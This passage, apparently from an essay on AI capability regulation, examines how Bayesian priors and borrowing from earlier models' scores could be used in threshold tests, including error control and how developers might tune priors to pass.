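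*FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, calls it discouraging that the draft lists calibration first, and raises concerns about mixing Bayesian and frequentist reasoning. The draft seems to reflect some of the same concern, since it advises against measuring a prior's influence by how much it raises the type I error rate, partly because it is inconsistent to adopt a prior that makes an effect likely and then judge that prior by assuming there is no effect.

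Even without a fixed error rate, sponsors have to show how their procedure would perform if the prior were wrong. The draft calls for simulations under several plausible priors, including pessimistic ones. In the running example, with a pass mark of 56.5, only about 0.5% of the models that pass are above the threshold if true capabilities follow the prior centred on 50. If true capabilities are centred on 60 instead, with the same spread, about 8% of the models that pass are above it. A regulator could set a limit on this percentage under the pessimistic prior.

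Golchi and Morita average the error rate over a prior instead of taking it at the boundary. They build that prior from the outside data and restrict it to cases where the claim is false. Under the prior centred on 50, models above the threshold pass about 9% of the time on average, compared with 19% for a model exactly at 60. Using the average allows borrowing from the outside data, but the average depends on the same prior that the regulator wanted to check.

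### Borrowing with a guaranteed error limit

Some recent methods guarantee an error rate as long as the old data do not differ too much from the new data. Kimura and Tamano (2026), in *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, note that guarding against every possible mismatch forces the weight on old data to zero. They therefore ask the analyst to state the largest mismatch to guard against, called the radius. Their method corrects the result for the worst mismatch within that radius, then chooses the weight that gives the best chance of detecting a real effect in the worst case.

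Applied to the capability threshold, a model passes at the 5% level if:

(1 − w) × score + w × forecast + w × radius + 1.645 × standard error ≤ 60

Here w is the weight on the forecast. Suppose the forecast is 50, the average of the four predecessors' scores, and the standard error of measurement is 2 points. The developer wants the best chance of passing a model whose true score is 50. With a radius of 3 points, the best weight is 0.6, which raises the worst-case chance of passing from 80% to 94%. With a radius of 5 points or more, the best weight is zero, and the pass mark is the usual 53.4.

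Successive AI models will often differ by more than that. The predecessors improved by 4 points per release, so the new model should be about 10 points above their average. A forecast that included the trend would do better. But if true steps vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the radius must be about 6 points to cover 95% of them, which is still too large. An honest developer would therefore get no benefit from the old data. If a developer falsely claimed a radius of 3, a model exactly at the threshold would pass about 68% of the time instead of 5%.

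In Kimura and Tamano's simulations, a new trial of 200 patients could borrow data from 500 earlier patients. When the two groups matched, borrowing raised the chance of detecting a real effect from 40% to 77%, with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. When the groups differed substantially, the method stopped borrowing and did as well as the new trial alone. A robust mixture prior had a false-positive rate of up to 8.1% in one of these scenarios, although the paper describes that prior's error control as strict.

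These simulations estimated the radius from the data, but in an application to colorectal cancer the analysts set it themselves, and their choice strongly affected the results. Tumours shrank in 36.7% of the earlier control patients but only 12.8% of the new ones. With a radius of zero, the method borrowed the equivalent of 294 patients and cut the estimated benefit of the treatment from 15.6 percentage points to 6.5. With a radius of 10 points, it borrowed nothing. Kimura and Tamano describe the result with a radius of zero as an optimal balance between efficiency and validity, but that radius assumes no mismatch between the two control groups, whose response rates differed by 24 points.

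Stating a radius is still better than choosing a prior's standard deviation, because an outsider can understand and dispute a claim like "the new model is at most 3 points more capable than its predecessors' average."

### Scoring priors on past models

A regulator could check how well a developer's earlier priors predicted the scores that followed, instead of restricting the prior. For each past model, the assessor calculates the probability density that the published prior gave to the observed score, allowing for the evaluation's error. A prior does well if it gave the score a high density, so it has to be accurate and suitably narrow. The assessor then multiplies the densities over several models (or adds their logarithms) to get the developer's record.

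In the running example, the alternative to OIML's averaging method is the forecast from release steps, which has a standard deviation of 5. Both methods can predict each of the scores 52, 56 and 57 from the scores before it. The step method gave these scores 1.5, 2.2 and 1.6 times as much density as the averaging method, so it gave the three scores together about 5 times as much.

A single result could reverse that comparison. If the last model had scored 48 instead of 57, the averaging method would have come out ahead by about 1.5 to 1. Small biases are even harder to detect. Suppose a developer always sets its prior means 3 points too low, which is enough to turn the running example's 6% into 3%. Individual scores scatter around the forecast by about 7 points, so it would take about 23 models for the bias to reach two standard errors. OpenAI took 13 months to make the six steps from GPT-5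 to GPT-6 Astra, and at that pace 23 steps would take about four years. By then the developer would probably be using different training methods, and a good record with the old ones might mean little.

Pooling the records of several developers provides more data, but if a new technique makes the whole field progress faster than expected, every prior from that year would be wrong in the same direction. The records also compare priors with evaluation scores rather than true capability, so a prior that repeats an error shared by all the evaluations will look accurate. They mainly test the middle of the distribution, not the upper tail.

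Scoring would also do little to deter a developer that needs a particular verdict. Moving the prior mean from 50 to 48.9 turns the fail into a pass, but lowers the density given to the score by only about 1% on average. A developer could also forecast its minor updates honestly for years and bias only the prior for a model near the threshold. Such records are useful because they can expose priors that are badly wrong or far too narrow, but the other rules would still have to limit small adjustments.
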